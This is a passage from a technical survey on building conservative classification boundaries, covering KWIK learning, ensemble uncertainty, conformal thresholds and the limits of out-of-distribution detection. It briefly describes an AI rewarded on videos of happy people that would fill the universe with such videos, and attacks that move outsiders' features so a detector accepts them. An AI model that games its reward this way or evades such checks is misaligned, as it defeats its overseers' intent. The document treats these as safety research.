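The size of A depends on which hypotheses the builder allows. If they are ranges of shaft length and the accepted screwdrivers run from 60 to 200 mm, every range that fits includes all of 60 to 200 mm. One of them is exactly that range, so A is again the smallest region. In the number-guessing game, the four rules agree only on 3, 5, 13 and 19, because one rule accepts only those numbers. Without that rule, the other three also agree on 7, 11 and 17. The builder still needs a preference for simple rules, and applies it by leaving out the overly specific ones.

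### Tanks and sunshine

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the idea with a well-known parable. The US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well on so little data that the researchers became suspicious. All the Soviet tanks had posed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to measure brightness. If the concept is "American tank", two rules fit the training photographs equally well:

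| Photograph | Rule based on tank type | Rule based on brightness | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tank, cloudy | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Soviet tank, sunny | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| American tank, sunny | Accept | Reject | Undecided |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Reject | Accept | Undecided |

The training set contains only the first two kinds of photograph, so adding more of those will not show how to classify the other two. A system that keeps both rules can detect when they disagree and ask a person. One labelled photograph of an American tank in sunshine then eliminates one of the rules. If no person is available, the system can reject every photograph on which the rules disagree, but it will then reject American tanks in sunshine.

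All this assumes that both rules are in the set. Taylor and colleagues say that a Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability for each possible setting of its parameters, would become unsure about the right photographs if it had a variable for how much the light level matters. They think having the right variables is quite difficult in practice.

### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turn the idea into a formal guarantee. In their framework, known as KWIK, the learner starts with a class H of hypotheses, and an adversary picks the true one from it. In each round the adversary also picks an input. The learner either predicts the answer or outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and it sees the true answer (or a noisy version) only after a ⊥. It has to meet two conditions:

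- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within ε of the truth.
- The number of times it outputs ⊥ stays below a bound B(ε, δ), which should ideally be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple algorithm does this. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and predicts when they all agree. When they disagree, it outputs ⊥, receives the answer and discards the hypotheses that predicted incorrectly. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

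Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons, over a million different groups could be present on a given evening, but there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The algorithm needs at most 379 answers before it can correctly predict whether there will be a fight on any evening.

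The error rates in earlier sections apply to inputs that resemble the test set. KWIK is the only method so far with a guarantee that holds no matter who chooses the inputs, so the guarantee would still apply during a search for the cheapest acceptable screwdriver.

However, a learner that must be certain may have to abstain a huge number of times. Suppose the concept is a conjunction, so an item belongs only if it has every feature on some list, and the learner doesn't know which of n yes-or-no features are on that list. Li, Littman and Walsh report that the number of ⊥ outputs a KWIK learner needs may grow as 2<sup>n/2</sup>, which is about a million for 40 features. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for certainty excessively strong, because in the worst case a learner isn't sure until it has seen 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 examples.

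A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes in learning a conjunction, or 41 in this case. It answers "no" whenever it is unsure, so every mistake is a false rejection. This suits a conservative concept much better, because such a concept can reject an item without being certain that it lies outside. But the learner improves only if someone tells it about each false rejection, so a person has to review the rejected items.

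### When no hypothesis is right

The guarantee fails if the true rule is missing from H. If H contained only rules about brightness, all the remaining rules would soon classify a sunny American tank as Soviet. The learner would not correct this error, because it receives answers only after it outputs ⊥. Likewise, if none of the hypotheses about burritos depends on the toxin, they will all accept the poisoned burrito.

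Szita and Szepesvári relax the assumption in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) by letting the best hypothesis in H have some error. They find that learning can become "substantially slower" even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person must supply can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when every hypothesis is linear. This would again make the method unusable for a concept defined by 40 measurements.

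Noise also makes the learner abstain more. The KWIK bound for learning a coin's bias to within ε with confidence 1 − δ is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ), or about 1,060 tosses for an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 99%. And if the learner discards hypotheses at their first mistake, a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the true hypothesis. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off. The learner has to discard hypotheses more slowly, but the remaining hypotheses then disagree for longer, so it abstains more often. A builder with 200 bad items among 10,000 accepted examples would face this trade-off.

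Other papers allow some mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) places KWIK at one end of a scale and learners that must always guess at the other, and proposes a general but inefficient algorithm for finite classes in the settings between them. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, consider a stream of T inputs that mostly come from one fixed distribution, with some chosen by an adversary. They count every wrong prediction against the learner, but count an abstention only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

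Earlier work showed that a learner with full access to the distribution can keep the expected total of wrong predictions and needless questions over T inputs to a multiple of log T. Edelman and Goel prove that without this access, the total must grow at least as fast as √T for some very simple classes. Leaving constants aside, that is 1,000 errors instead of about 14 over a million inputs. This is a reason to collect plenty of ordinary examples before exposing a boundary to an optimizer. But the total counts a needless question the same as a wrong prediction, so even a small total would not satisfy a specification that treats false acceptance as the dangerous error.

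### Sampling a few networks

Nobody can list every neural network that fits 10,000 scans, so practical methods compare a small sample. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one network, each trained from different random starting weights. Bayesian methods approximate the posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the data. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network. Some networks switch off random units during training. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout also does this at prediction time and treats each pass through the network as a different model.

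Distance-aware networks need only one pass. The best known, SNGP, limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that SNGP is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence closely matches its accuracy. It also reports that MC dropout covers only the area around a single solution and underestimates uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs.

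Agreement among five networks is much weaker evidence than agreement among all the networks that fit the training data. Suppose five classifiers separate awls from screwdrivers by length, with cut-offs between 52 and 58 mm. They disagree about a 55 mm tool, but all accept a ten-metre rod because none has learned an upper limit. Hein and colleagues proved that a single network's confidence grows with distance from the training data, and averaging several networks does not prevent this. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) mentions this overconfidence when it warns against treating measures of disagreement as universally reliable detectors.

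### Splitting the entropy

The usual measure of disagreement comes from entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, for an even choice between two answers. If θ stands for the weights of a model drawn from the ensemble or posterior, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(E<sub>θ</sub>[p(y | x, θ)]) = E<sub>θ</sub>[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ)

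The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, and represents epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when every model gives the same probabilities. These are some invented cases, with the probability that each model gives to "screwdriver":

| Models' probabilities | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Mutual information | Lowest probability |
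|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 0.342 | 0.056 | 0.286 | 0.01 |

The first two rows have the same total entropy. In the first, each model gives a fairly high probability to a different label, so another labelled example could show which model is right. In the second, both models give the labels similar probabilities, so their predictions don't conflict.

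Mutual information alone makes a poor boundary for a conservative concept. A threshold of 0.3 would accept the second row, where no model confidently classifies the item as a screwdriver. It would also accept the last row, where one model assigns a very low probability and the other nine assign high ones. The rule that every hypothesis must accept an item corresponds to the last column. A builder can accept an item only if its lowest probability is above, say, 0.95, which rejects all four rows. The average is less sensitive to one badly trained model, but a conservative concept should reject an item that even one model gives a low probability, despite the risk of a false rejection.

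A single disagreement score also doesn't show what the models disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* compares two errors on cases of grade 3 severity. The model predicted grade 0 in one case, a catastrophic miss, and grade 2 in the other. The mutual information was almost the same for both, at 0.024 and 0.027.

### How the estimates hold up under shift

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites an influential 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that many uncertainty estimates get worse on shifted data, and finds a similar trend in its own tests. When CIFAR-10 photographs were corrupted more severely, rejecting the least certain ones removed errors less effectively.

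*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) applied Ovadia and colleagues' protocol to a current set of methods. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on clean photographs, on the most severe corruptions, and on images of house numbers. With MC dropout, accuracy fell from 93.6% on clean photographs to 57.8% on corrupted ones, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 2 to 25 percentage points. Deep ensembles did best on all three tests, outperforming BatchEnsemble, a method that needs fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights.

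Pretrained models do not change this ranking much. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found that MC dropout was often less accurate than a single ordinary model, while deep ensembles were well calibrated on most data sets, though not on photographs of pets. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Ensembles of models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones gave the best overall results. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary inputs.

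These results measure calibration under shift, which is slightly different from what a conservative concept needs. A well-calibrated model can still confidently accept a three-millimetre screwdriver that the concept should reject.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show how much the choice of test matters. They compared fourteen methods on pictures that many people had labelled, which let them estimate the true spread of answers and so measure regret, the part of a model's error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Rankings by regret differed largely from rankings by OOD detection, and some pairs of methods that ranked top and bottom on one task swapped places on another.

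The disagreement would remain even with perfect estimates. Paplhám and colleagues explain that the best score for OOD detection is the density ratio discussed earlier, which does not depend on how well the model predicts labels. A builder should therefore choose an ensemble by how often it falsely accepts the near outsiders in the specification, rather than by its general reputation for good uncertainty estimates.

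### What more data does to disagreement

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that epistemic uncertainty is in principle the wrong quantity for detecting outsiders. With unlimited data from the known categories, the posterior contracts to a single setting of the weights, and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input, including outsiders. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would therefore miss all of them.

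They tested this by training a linear layer to classify images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, until it approached that of a single network with no uncertainty over its weights. This is a serious defect, because the detector gets worse as its builder gathers more accepted examples.

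But a linear layer is a very small class of hypotheses. In the shaft-length example, where awls are 20 to 50 mm long and screwdrivers are 60 to 200 mm, rules of the form "longer than a" disagree only between 50 and 60 mm. They all classify a ten-metre rod as a screwdriver, and more data can only shrink the range where they disagree. If the class also includes rules of the form "between a and b", b can be anything from 200 mm upward. Even unlimited screwdrivers from the same factory would not determine b if none were longer than 200 mm, so the rules would still disagree about a 300 mm tool.

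*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that what the data leave open depends on the hypothesis class and its constraints. It concludes that adding an uncertainty estimate to a finished network cannot work in general, because the estimate cannot supply constraints that the class lacks. The paper agrees with Li and colleagues about most existing detectors but attributes the problem to the choice of hypotheses.

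A class can also be too rich. If it contains every possible set of lengths, the rules disagree about every length outside the training set, so only the training lengths are accepted.

Distance-aware priors are a compromise. Suppose a Gaussian process assumes that the values of an unknown function at two lengths have a correlation of exp(−r/ℓ), where r is the distance between them and ℓ is 50 mm. Unlimited data have fixed the function everywhere from 60 to 200 mm. At a distance r beyond 200 mm, the share of the original variance that remains is

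1 − exp(−2r/ℓ)

This is 0.18 at 205 mm, 0.86 at 250 mm and 0.98 at 300 mm, and more data from the same range will not reduce it. The effect of more data depends on the prior, though. With a Gaussian kernel, the possible functions are so smooth that complete knowledge of one over any interval determines it everywhere. Knowing the function completely over the observed range would therefore remove even the uncertainty about the ten-metre rod, although with realistic amounts of data that uncertainty stays high.

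The data-limit argument therefore holds for small classes and for some smooth priors, but not for epistemic uncertainty in general. Li and colleagues' related objection, that the uncertainty is about which known label to assign, is also weaker if the hypotheses can output "not a screwdriver".

The measure also has some empirical support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three versions of epistemic uncertainty with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and mutual information was best at separating out unfamiliar pictures, although the result may depend on the kind of shift. But the reply doesn't provide a way to choose ℓ. The data inside the range are little help in deciding how quickly doubt should grow outside it, so the builder still has to set a kernel width and the scale of each feature, as with the one-class SVM.

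### Training hypotheses to disagree

Random restarts give a builder little control over which hypotheses the ensemble contains. All five networks may learn to classify by brightness because that is the easiest rule to learn. Some methods therefore train the members to differ.

Diversify and Disambiguate (Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, 2022) gives one network several output layers, or heads, and trains every head to fit the labelled examples. Training also penalizes the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled inputs from the setting where the system will work. This mutual information measures how well one head's answers predict another's across many inputs, whereas the one in the entropy formula concerns a single input. In a second stage, a few more labels determine which head to keep.

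Suppose there are 100 unlabelled tank photographs, 25 for each combination of tank and weather. Two heads that both measure brightness always give the same answer, so their mutual information is 0.69 nats. If one head measures brightness and the other recognizes the tank, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other, so their mutual information is zero and training favours this pair. But the method can't separate the two features if the unlabelled photographs again show only sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones, because the second pair then also gives identical answers and scores 0.69 nats.

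Stuart Armstrong reached the same conclusion from his work on concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a concept to situations where the features that once defined it no longer occur together. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a benchmark of faces with words written on them. In the training images, smiling faces are marked "happy" and the others are marked "sad". When the system is shown smiling faces marked "sad", it has to produce several candidate meanings for the labels, such as the expression and the text.

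An even simpler task uses pairs of handwritten digits, with a zero above a zero labelled "zero" and a one above a one labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but Armstrong points out that there are hundreds, since any curve in either digit is enough to tell the two labels apart. The useful split is between top and bottom if many of the unlabelled images show a zero above a one, but a different split is useful if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

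Armstrong's concept extrapolation tries to find the right extension of a concept, while a conservative concept only needs the right one to be among the candidates, and can reject anything the candidates classify differently. His example of an AI trained on videos of happy people shows the advantage. The hypothesis that fits best is that the reward is for the videos themselves, so a system that followed it would fill the universe with them. He believes the hypothesis that the reward is for actual happy people would not be hard to find as a lower-ranked candidate, though he says he hasn't proved it. A boundary that accepts only what fits both hypotheses would exclude a universe full of videos without having to work out which hypothesis was correct.

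The digit task has hundreds of features. If every curve gets its own head, at least one head will disagree with the others on almost any new handwriting, and the boundary will reject nearly everything. The builder therefore has to choose unlabelled data in which the features that matter occur separately and the others still occur together.

For the screwdriver machine, a natural source is the machine's own proposals. If it starts to suggest tiny screwdrivers, heads that learned shape and heads that learned size will disagree about them, and a person can label a few. (A later section covers what happens when an optimizer searches against an ensemble of reward models.)

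## Setting the threshold and estimating the error rates

Every method so far produces a score, which becomes a boundary only when the builder picks a threshold t. A simple choice is to place t just above the scores of most accepted examples. If those examples also trained the detector, they tend to score lower than new insiders, so the threshold rejects more of them than the builder intended. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this on 96 combinations of data and network, covering images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to reject 10% of insiders rejected 19.4% of new ones when set on training examples and 10.0% when set on held-out insiders.

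### Calibrating on held-out examples

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Set aside n accepted examples at random before fitting anything. Nobody may use them to train a network, choose features or tune a kernel width.
2. Fit the detector on the remaining examples and freeze it.
3. Compute the score u(x<sub>i</sub>) of each calibration example, as the held-out examples are called.
4. For each new input x, compute p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with u(x<sub>i</sub>) ≥ u(x)) / (n + 1).
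5. Reject x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the share of insiders that the builder is willing to reject.

The number p(x) is the conformal p-value. If x comes from the same process as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking of all the scores from highest to lowest. An x in place k has k − 1 calibration examples above it, so p(x) = k/(n + 1). The chance that p(x) is at most α is therefore the share of places with k/(n + 1) ≤ α, which cannot exceed α. Ties only raise p(x), which makes rejection rarer.

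With 999 calibration examples and α = 1%, the detector rejects x if at most 9 of them look at least as strange as x. An in-distribution input has a 1% chance of ranking among the ten strangest of the 1,000 examples, counting itself. With fewer than 99 calibration examples, the detector could never reject an input at this level, because the lowest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), would be above 0.01.

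The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. For about nine sets in ten, the true rate is between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%. Balachandran's plain detector, calibrated to reject 10%, rejected 9.9% on average, but it rejected more than 10% in 44% of runs, with a maximum of 15.8%.

The threshold in this example depends on only ten calibration examples, so checking the highest-scoring examples for contamination matters even more than in training. If five of the ten are bad items, the threshold is at the fifth-highest score among the good ones, and the detector accepts more strange inputs than the builder intended. The reviewer should remove only items that the specification excludes.

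Benchmarks conventionally set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution examples, but a conservative concept has no reason to accept that many. The screwdriver specification allows 30% false rejections, so its builder can reject any design if at most 299 of the 999 calibration examples are at least as strange. It makes sense to use the full allowance, since a stricter threshold can only reduce false acceptances. The false rejection rate on the machine's own proposals may still exceed 30%, because those proposals don't come from the process that produced the calibration examples.

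### What calibration leaves out

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. This is convenient, but it also means that calibration bounds the false rejection rate and does not bound the false acceptance rate. If u(x) were a random number independent of x, the procedure would still reject 1% of insiders, as guaranteed, but it would accept 99% of outsiders.

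Balachandran's stress test shows the two rates coming apart. The detector in the test keeps a frozen reserve of insiders, and Balachandran proves that its limit on false rejection holds even if an adversary chooses the outsiders. The limit was 10%. The attack moved each outsider's features part of the way toward those of the nearest insider in the reserve, with these average results over 72 runs at each strength:

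| Share of the distance moved | Insiders rejected | Outsiders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certified rate improved even as the detector went from catching most outsiders to catching almost none. From halfway on, it rejected outsiders imitating insiders less often than it rejected actual insiders. The attack changed features directly, and Balachandran leaves attacks on the inputs to future work, so the table doesn't show how hard it would be to make a real object with such features.

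The same gap appears in a test for whole batches of data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, monitor models that classify rows of a table after reading some labelled rows. They briefly retrain the model's last part to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a few labelled insiders. This is easier when the batch is unfamiliar, so an unusually low error on the labelled insiders raises an alarm. With K calibration rounds, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. The theorem about detection covers only far outsiders, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where the researchers estimated it. The monitor still matched or outperformed the alternatives on harmful shifts.

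A builder may also want to adjust the threshold as inputs change, without paying anyone to label them. Balachandran proves a limit on this by comparing two situations. In one, the insiders have changed and more of them now get high scores. In the other, the insiders are the same as before, but a share π of the inputs are outsiders that look exactly like the highest-scoring insiders. The unlabelled scores have the same distribution in both cases. A rule that rejects at most a share α of insiders in the first case can therefore detect at most

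α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the outsiders in the second. For α = 10% and π = 5%, this is 69%. Labels remove the limit, so a person should check some of the high-scoring inputs before anyone moves the threshold.

Detectors that update themselves using unlabelled inputs can fail much more severely. One type stores the inputs it classifies as outsiders and compares later inputs with them. When real outsiders were rare and arrived in bursts, Balachandran found that more than 90% of the stored inputs were insiders, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163. Only inputs that a person has reviewed should enter the calibration set or the detector's memory.

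### Bounding false acceptance

If the builder has a sample of outsiders, the conformal procedure also works with the roles reversed. The detector accepts x only if very few of m held-out outsiders look at least as familiar as x. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, m must be at least 9,999. With exactly 9,999, the detector accepts x only if it looks more familiar than all of them, so a single good screwdriver mislabeled as an outsider could set the threshold and make the concept nearly useless. The guarantee covers new outsiders from the same process as the sample.

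Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, manage without labelled outsiders. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error.) Their example is a survey of insects in freshwater samples, where some specimens belong to species absent from the training data. They need a clean set of insiders and an unlabelled mixture in which a known share π are outsiders. If F<sub>0</sub>(t), F<sub>m</sub>(t) and F<sub>a</sub>(t) are the shares of insiders, of the mixture and of outsiders that score at most t, then

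F<sub>a</sub>(t) = (F<sub>m</sub>(t) − (1 − π)F<sub>0</sub>(t)) / π

and F<sub>a</sub>(t) is the false-acceptance rate at threshold t. The builder takes the highest threshold at which the estimate stays below a target q.

Suppose π is 10%, and a threshold accepts 90% of the clean set and 82% of the mixture. The estimated false-acceptance rate is (0.82 − 0.81)/0.1 = 10%. If the mixture figure were 81.5%, the estimate would be 5%. Dividing by π magnifies every sampling error, so the method needs a lot of data. To guarantee with probability 1 − δ that the true rate is at most q + ε, each set must contain more than

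½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

items. For δ = 5% this gives:

| Outsiders in the mixture | Permitted error ε | Items needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 315,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 35 million |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 2 billion |

The last row is the least that the screwdriver specification would require, with q set to practically zero.

The formula overestimates how many items the method needs. In an artificial test with 10% outsiders, a target of 98% detection and 10,000 items per set, the method detected 97.5% of outsiders on average, although the theorem requires about 860,000 items to guarantee that rate. With 1% outsiders and 100 items, the method detected only 71%. On six real data sets, it falsely rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of insiders.

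An upper bound on π is enough for the guarantee if the detector tends to give outsiders higher scores, but a loose bound increases false rejections. When Liu and colleagues overstated π by at most one percentage point, the false rejection rate rose by 1 to 34 points.

The guarantee also requires future outsiders to come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. Liu and colleagues say this makes the guarantee unsuitable for adversarial settings. It could suit a builder who inspects screwdrivers from a factory with a stable set of faults.

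Siddiqui and colleagues took a different route in 2016, defining anomalies by rare patterns and not by where they come from. In a simplified version, the builder lists M patterns in advance, such as "shaft longer than 200 mm" or "steel with more than 2% nickel". The detector rejects any item that matches a pattern seldom found among the accepted examples. By a standard bound on sampling error,

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

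accepted examples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the detector rejects every pattern rarer than a chosen rate τ and none more common than τ + ε. For 1,000 patterns, ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, that is about 212,000 examples. A million patterns would need only about 350,000.

This guarantee concerns only how often the accepted process produces each pattern, so it holds no matter who chooses the outsiders. Rejecting outsiders now depends on the assumption that each one matches a rare pattern on the list. If no pattern on the list involves a toxin, the poisoned burrito matches nothing rare and the detector accepts it.

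### Limits on learning from insiders alone

Each of these results depends on an assumption about the outsiders. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more insiders, approaches the lowest error possible within its class of rules. It must do so for every pairing of insiders and outsiders in a stated collection, whatever share of the inputs are outsiders.

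If the collection includes every possible pairing, the task is unlearnable for any class with at least two different ways of separating insiders from outsiders. One cause is overlap, as when some awls have exactly the same measurements as some screwdrivers. Accepting everything makes no errors on insiders, and rejecting everything makes none on outsiders, so the lowest possible error on each group alone is zero. Learning can succeed only if the lowest combined error equals the weighted average of those two, which is also zero. But any rule must misjudge either the awls or the screwdrivers that share their measurements. The best choice depends on how common each is, which can't be learned from a training set of insiders.

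Fang and colleagues show that even without the overlap, the task stays unlearnable if the class has a finite VC dimension, meaning its flexibility is limited, and its rules can accept infinitely many inputs. Ordinary neural networks usually meet the first condition. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so measuring ranking quality instead of errors doesn't avoid the problem.

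They also identify cases where learning can succeed. For a single category with no overlap and finitely many possible inputs, it succeeds if and only if the class contains practically every possible rule. One algorithm that then works is to accept exactly the items in the training set, which is the memorized list from the guessing game. With enough training data, the list will include every insider, but this guarantee can have little practical value because a finite set of inputs can still be enormous. There are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible images in the CIFAR-10 format.

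A more useful result applies when there are finitely many possible insider distributions and inputs are bounded. Learning then succeeds exactly when, for each insider distribution, one rule in the class is nearly the best on those insiders and on all the outsiders under consideration. A builder can treat this as a requirement to name the outsiders in the specification and check that the chosen features allow one boundary to exclude them all without losing the insiders. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, though they think detection can be learned for images when the outsiders differ clearly in both content and style.

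The theorems are less damaging to a conservative concept than to OOD detection in general. They rule out an algorithm that always comes close to the best combined error, but they still allow a boundary that accepts few outsiders and rejects many insiders. In the extreme case, a boundary that rejects everything has no false acceptances. But insiders alone can't give the builder a general assurance that a boundary is both safe and nearly as useful as possible.

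### What the benchmarks measure

Without a general guarantee, builders rely on test results. Many comparisons collect figures from different papers. Tamang and colleagues, for example, chart the highest figure reported for each method without rerunning any of them, so differences in data and tuning can account for part of a ranking. The OpenOOD benchmark suite instead fixes the test sets. Pasarkar and Dieng describe how it separates near from far outsiders:

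| Insiders | Near outsiders | Far outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

Most detectors were tuned on a mixture of in-distribution images and random noise, following OpenOOD's practice. This keeps the out-of-distribution test images out of the tuning, but noise looks very different from out-of-distribution images that resemble the in-distribution ones, so settings that work for noise may not work for the harder test sets.

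In the maximum-logit results of Li and colleagues (2025), even the best network accepted 45% of near outsiders. In Balachandran's tests, which mix near and far outsiders, a plain detector set to reject 5% of insiders accepted about 38% of outsiders on average.

OOD detection and open-set recognition have separate benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that methods' results on the two correlate strongly. A builder can therefore use either to narrow the choice of detector. Open-set tests often take their unknown categories from the same collection as the known ones, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by noticing a different camera or photographic style.

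Version 1.5 of OpenOOD added a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector should also accept covariate-shifted images, such as corrupted photographs. This test suits a builder who expects to use a new camera. For a conservative concept, the builder should divide these images into those that the specification's list of allowed variations covers and those it doesn't, and report the results for each group separately.

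Errors in the test labels can change how detectors rank. Some older test sets for ImageNet contain pictures of ImageNet's own categories, mislabeled as outsiders. (NINCO, one of the near sets above, stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects".) In a hypothetical test set, 20% of the "outsiders" are really insiders. Detector A accepts 30% of the true outsiders and 95% of the mislabeled insiders, so its measured false-acceptance rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95% = 43%. Detector B reacts to photographic style and accepts 38% of both groups, so its measured rate is 38%. B ranks higher although it accepts more true outsiders. The builder should look through the "outsiders" that a detector accepts before trusting its score.

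### From rates to counts

An error rate doesn't show how many bad items get through or how much work the rejections create. Both depend on how common outsiders are. Take 100,000 inputs and a detector that accepts 95% of insiders and 45% of outsiders, like Li and colleagues' best network:

| Share of outsiders | Insiders rejected | Outsiders rejected | Outsiders accepted | Outsiders among rejected items | Outsiders among accepted items |
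|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,995 | 55 | 45 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 4,950 | 550 | 450 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 55% | 5% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 27,500 | 22,500 | 92% | 32% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the top row, 99.95% of accepted items are good, but this is mainly because outsiders are rare. A machine that proposes unusual designs may be closer to the bottom row.

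At two minutes per item, a person would need about 183 hours to review the 5,500 rejected items in the 1% row, and nine out of ten would be insiders. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* warns that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust, and a tired reviewer may start approving items without looking. Reviewing rejected items also doesn't catch the 450 outsiders that the detector accepted.

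Using two thresholds reduces the number of items people must review. The detector could automatically reject everything with a p-value of at most 0.01 and send a person only the items between 0.01 and 0.05. That cuts the insiders under review from about 4,950 to about 3,960, but the detector rejects the other 990 without review. A builder who uses the boundary to vet a machine's designs can go further and discard most rejected designs unseen. People then have time for the undecided cases in the specification and for checking a random sample of accepted designs, which is the only way to find false acceptances during use.

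Statisticians often control a different quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged items that are really insiders. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes earlier work that controls this rate with conformal p-values from any score, and develops further bounds on the actual share. Controlling the rate helps when investigating each flagged item takes a lot of work. But where outsiders are rare, keeping the share low means flagging only the strangest items, so more outsiders are accepted. A conservative concept should limit false acceptance first and reduce the number of reviews second.

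### What zero errors can support

Suppose a builder tests the finished boundary on 3,000 outsiders and it rejects every one. If the boundary's false-acceptance rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)<sup>3,000</sup>. At r = 0.1% that is about 5%, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

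The builder therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an error to support the limit of 1 in 10,000. If one false acceptance occurs, the number rises to about 47,400. The reversed conformal procedure needs only 9,999 outsiders, about a third of the error-free figure, because it bounds the rate only on average over possible samples.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand photographs of 30 miniature screwdrivers are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, because a detector that rejects one photograph of an object will probably reject the others. Thirty trials without an error support an upper bound of only about 10% on the error rate. For data that arrive in independent blocks of lengths l<sub>j</sub>, Balachandran uses an effective sample size of n²/Σl<sub>j</sub>², which is also 30 for 30 blocks of 100 photographs.

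Choosing the boundary on the same test used to estimate its error rate also weakens the result. If the builder tries 20 boundaries on the same 3,000 outsiders and keeps one that made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. It is better to choose the boundary on one set of outsiders and test it on another.

A bound also applies only to the mixture of outsiders in the test. If the 3,000 consist of 1,000 miniatures, 1,000 chisels and 1,000 awls, zero errors support a bound of 0.1% for an even mixture of the three, but only 0.3% for any one of them. The test supports no bound for designs that a search selects because the boundary accepts them.

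## Drawing a boundary around safe requests to a language model

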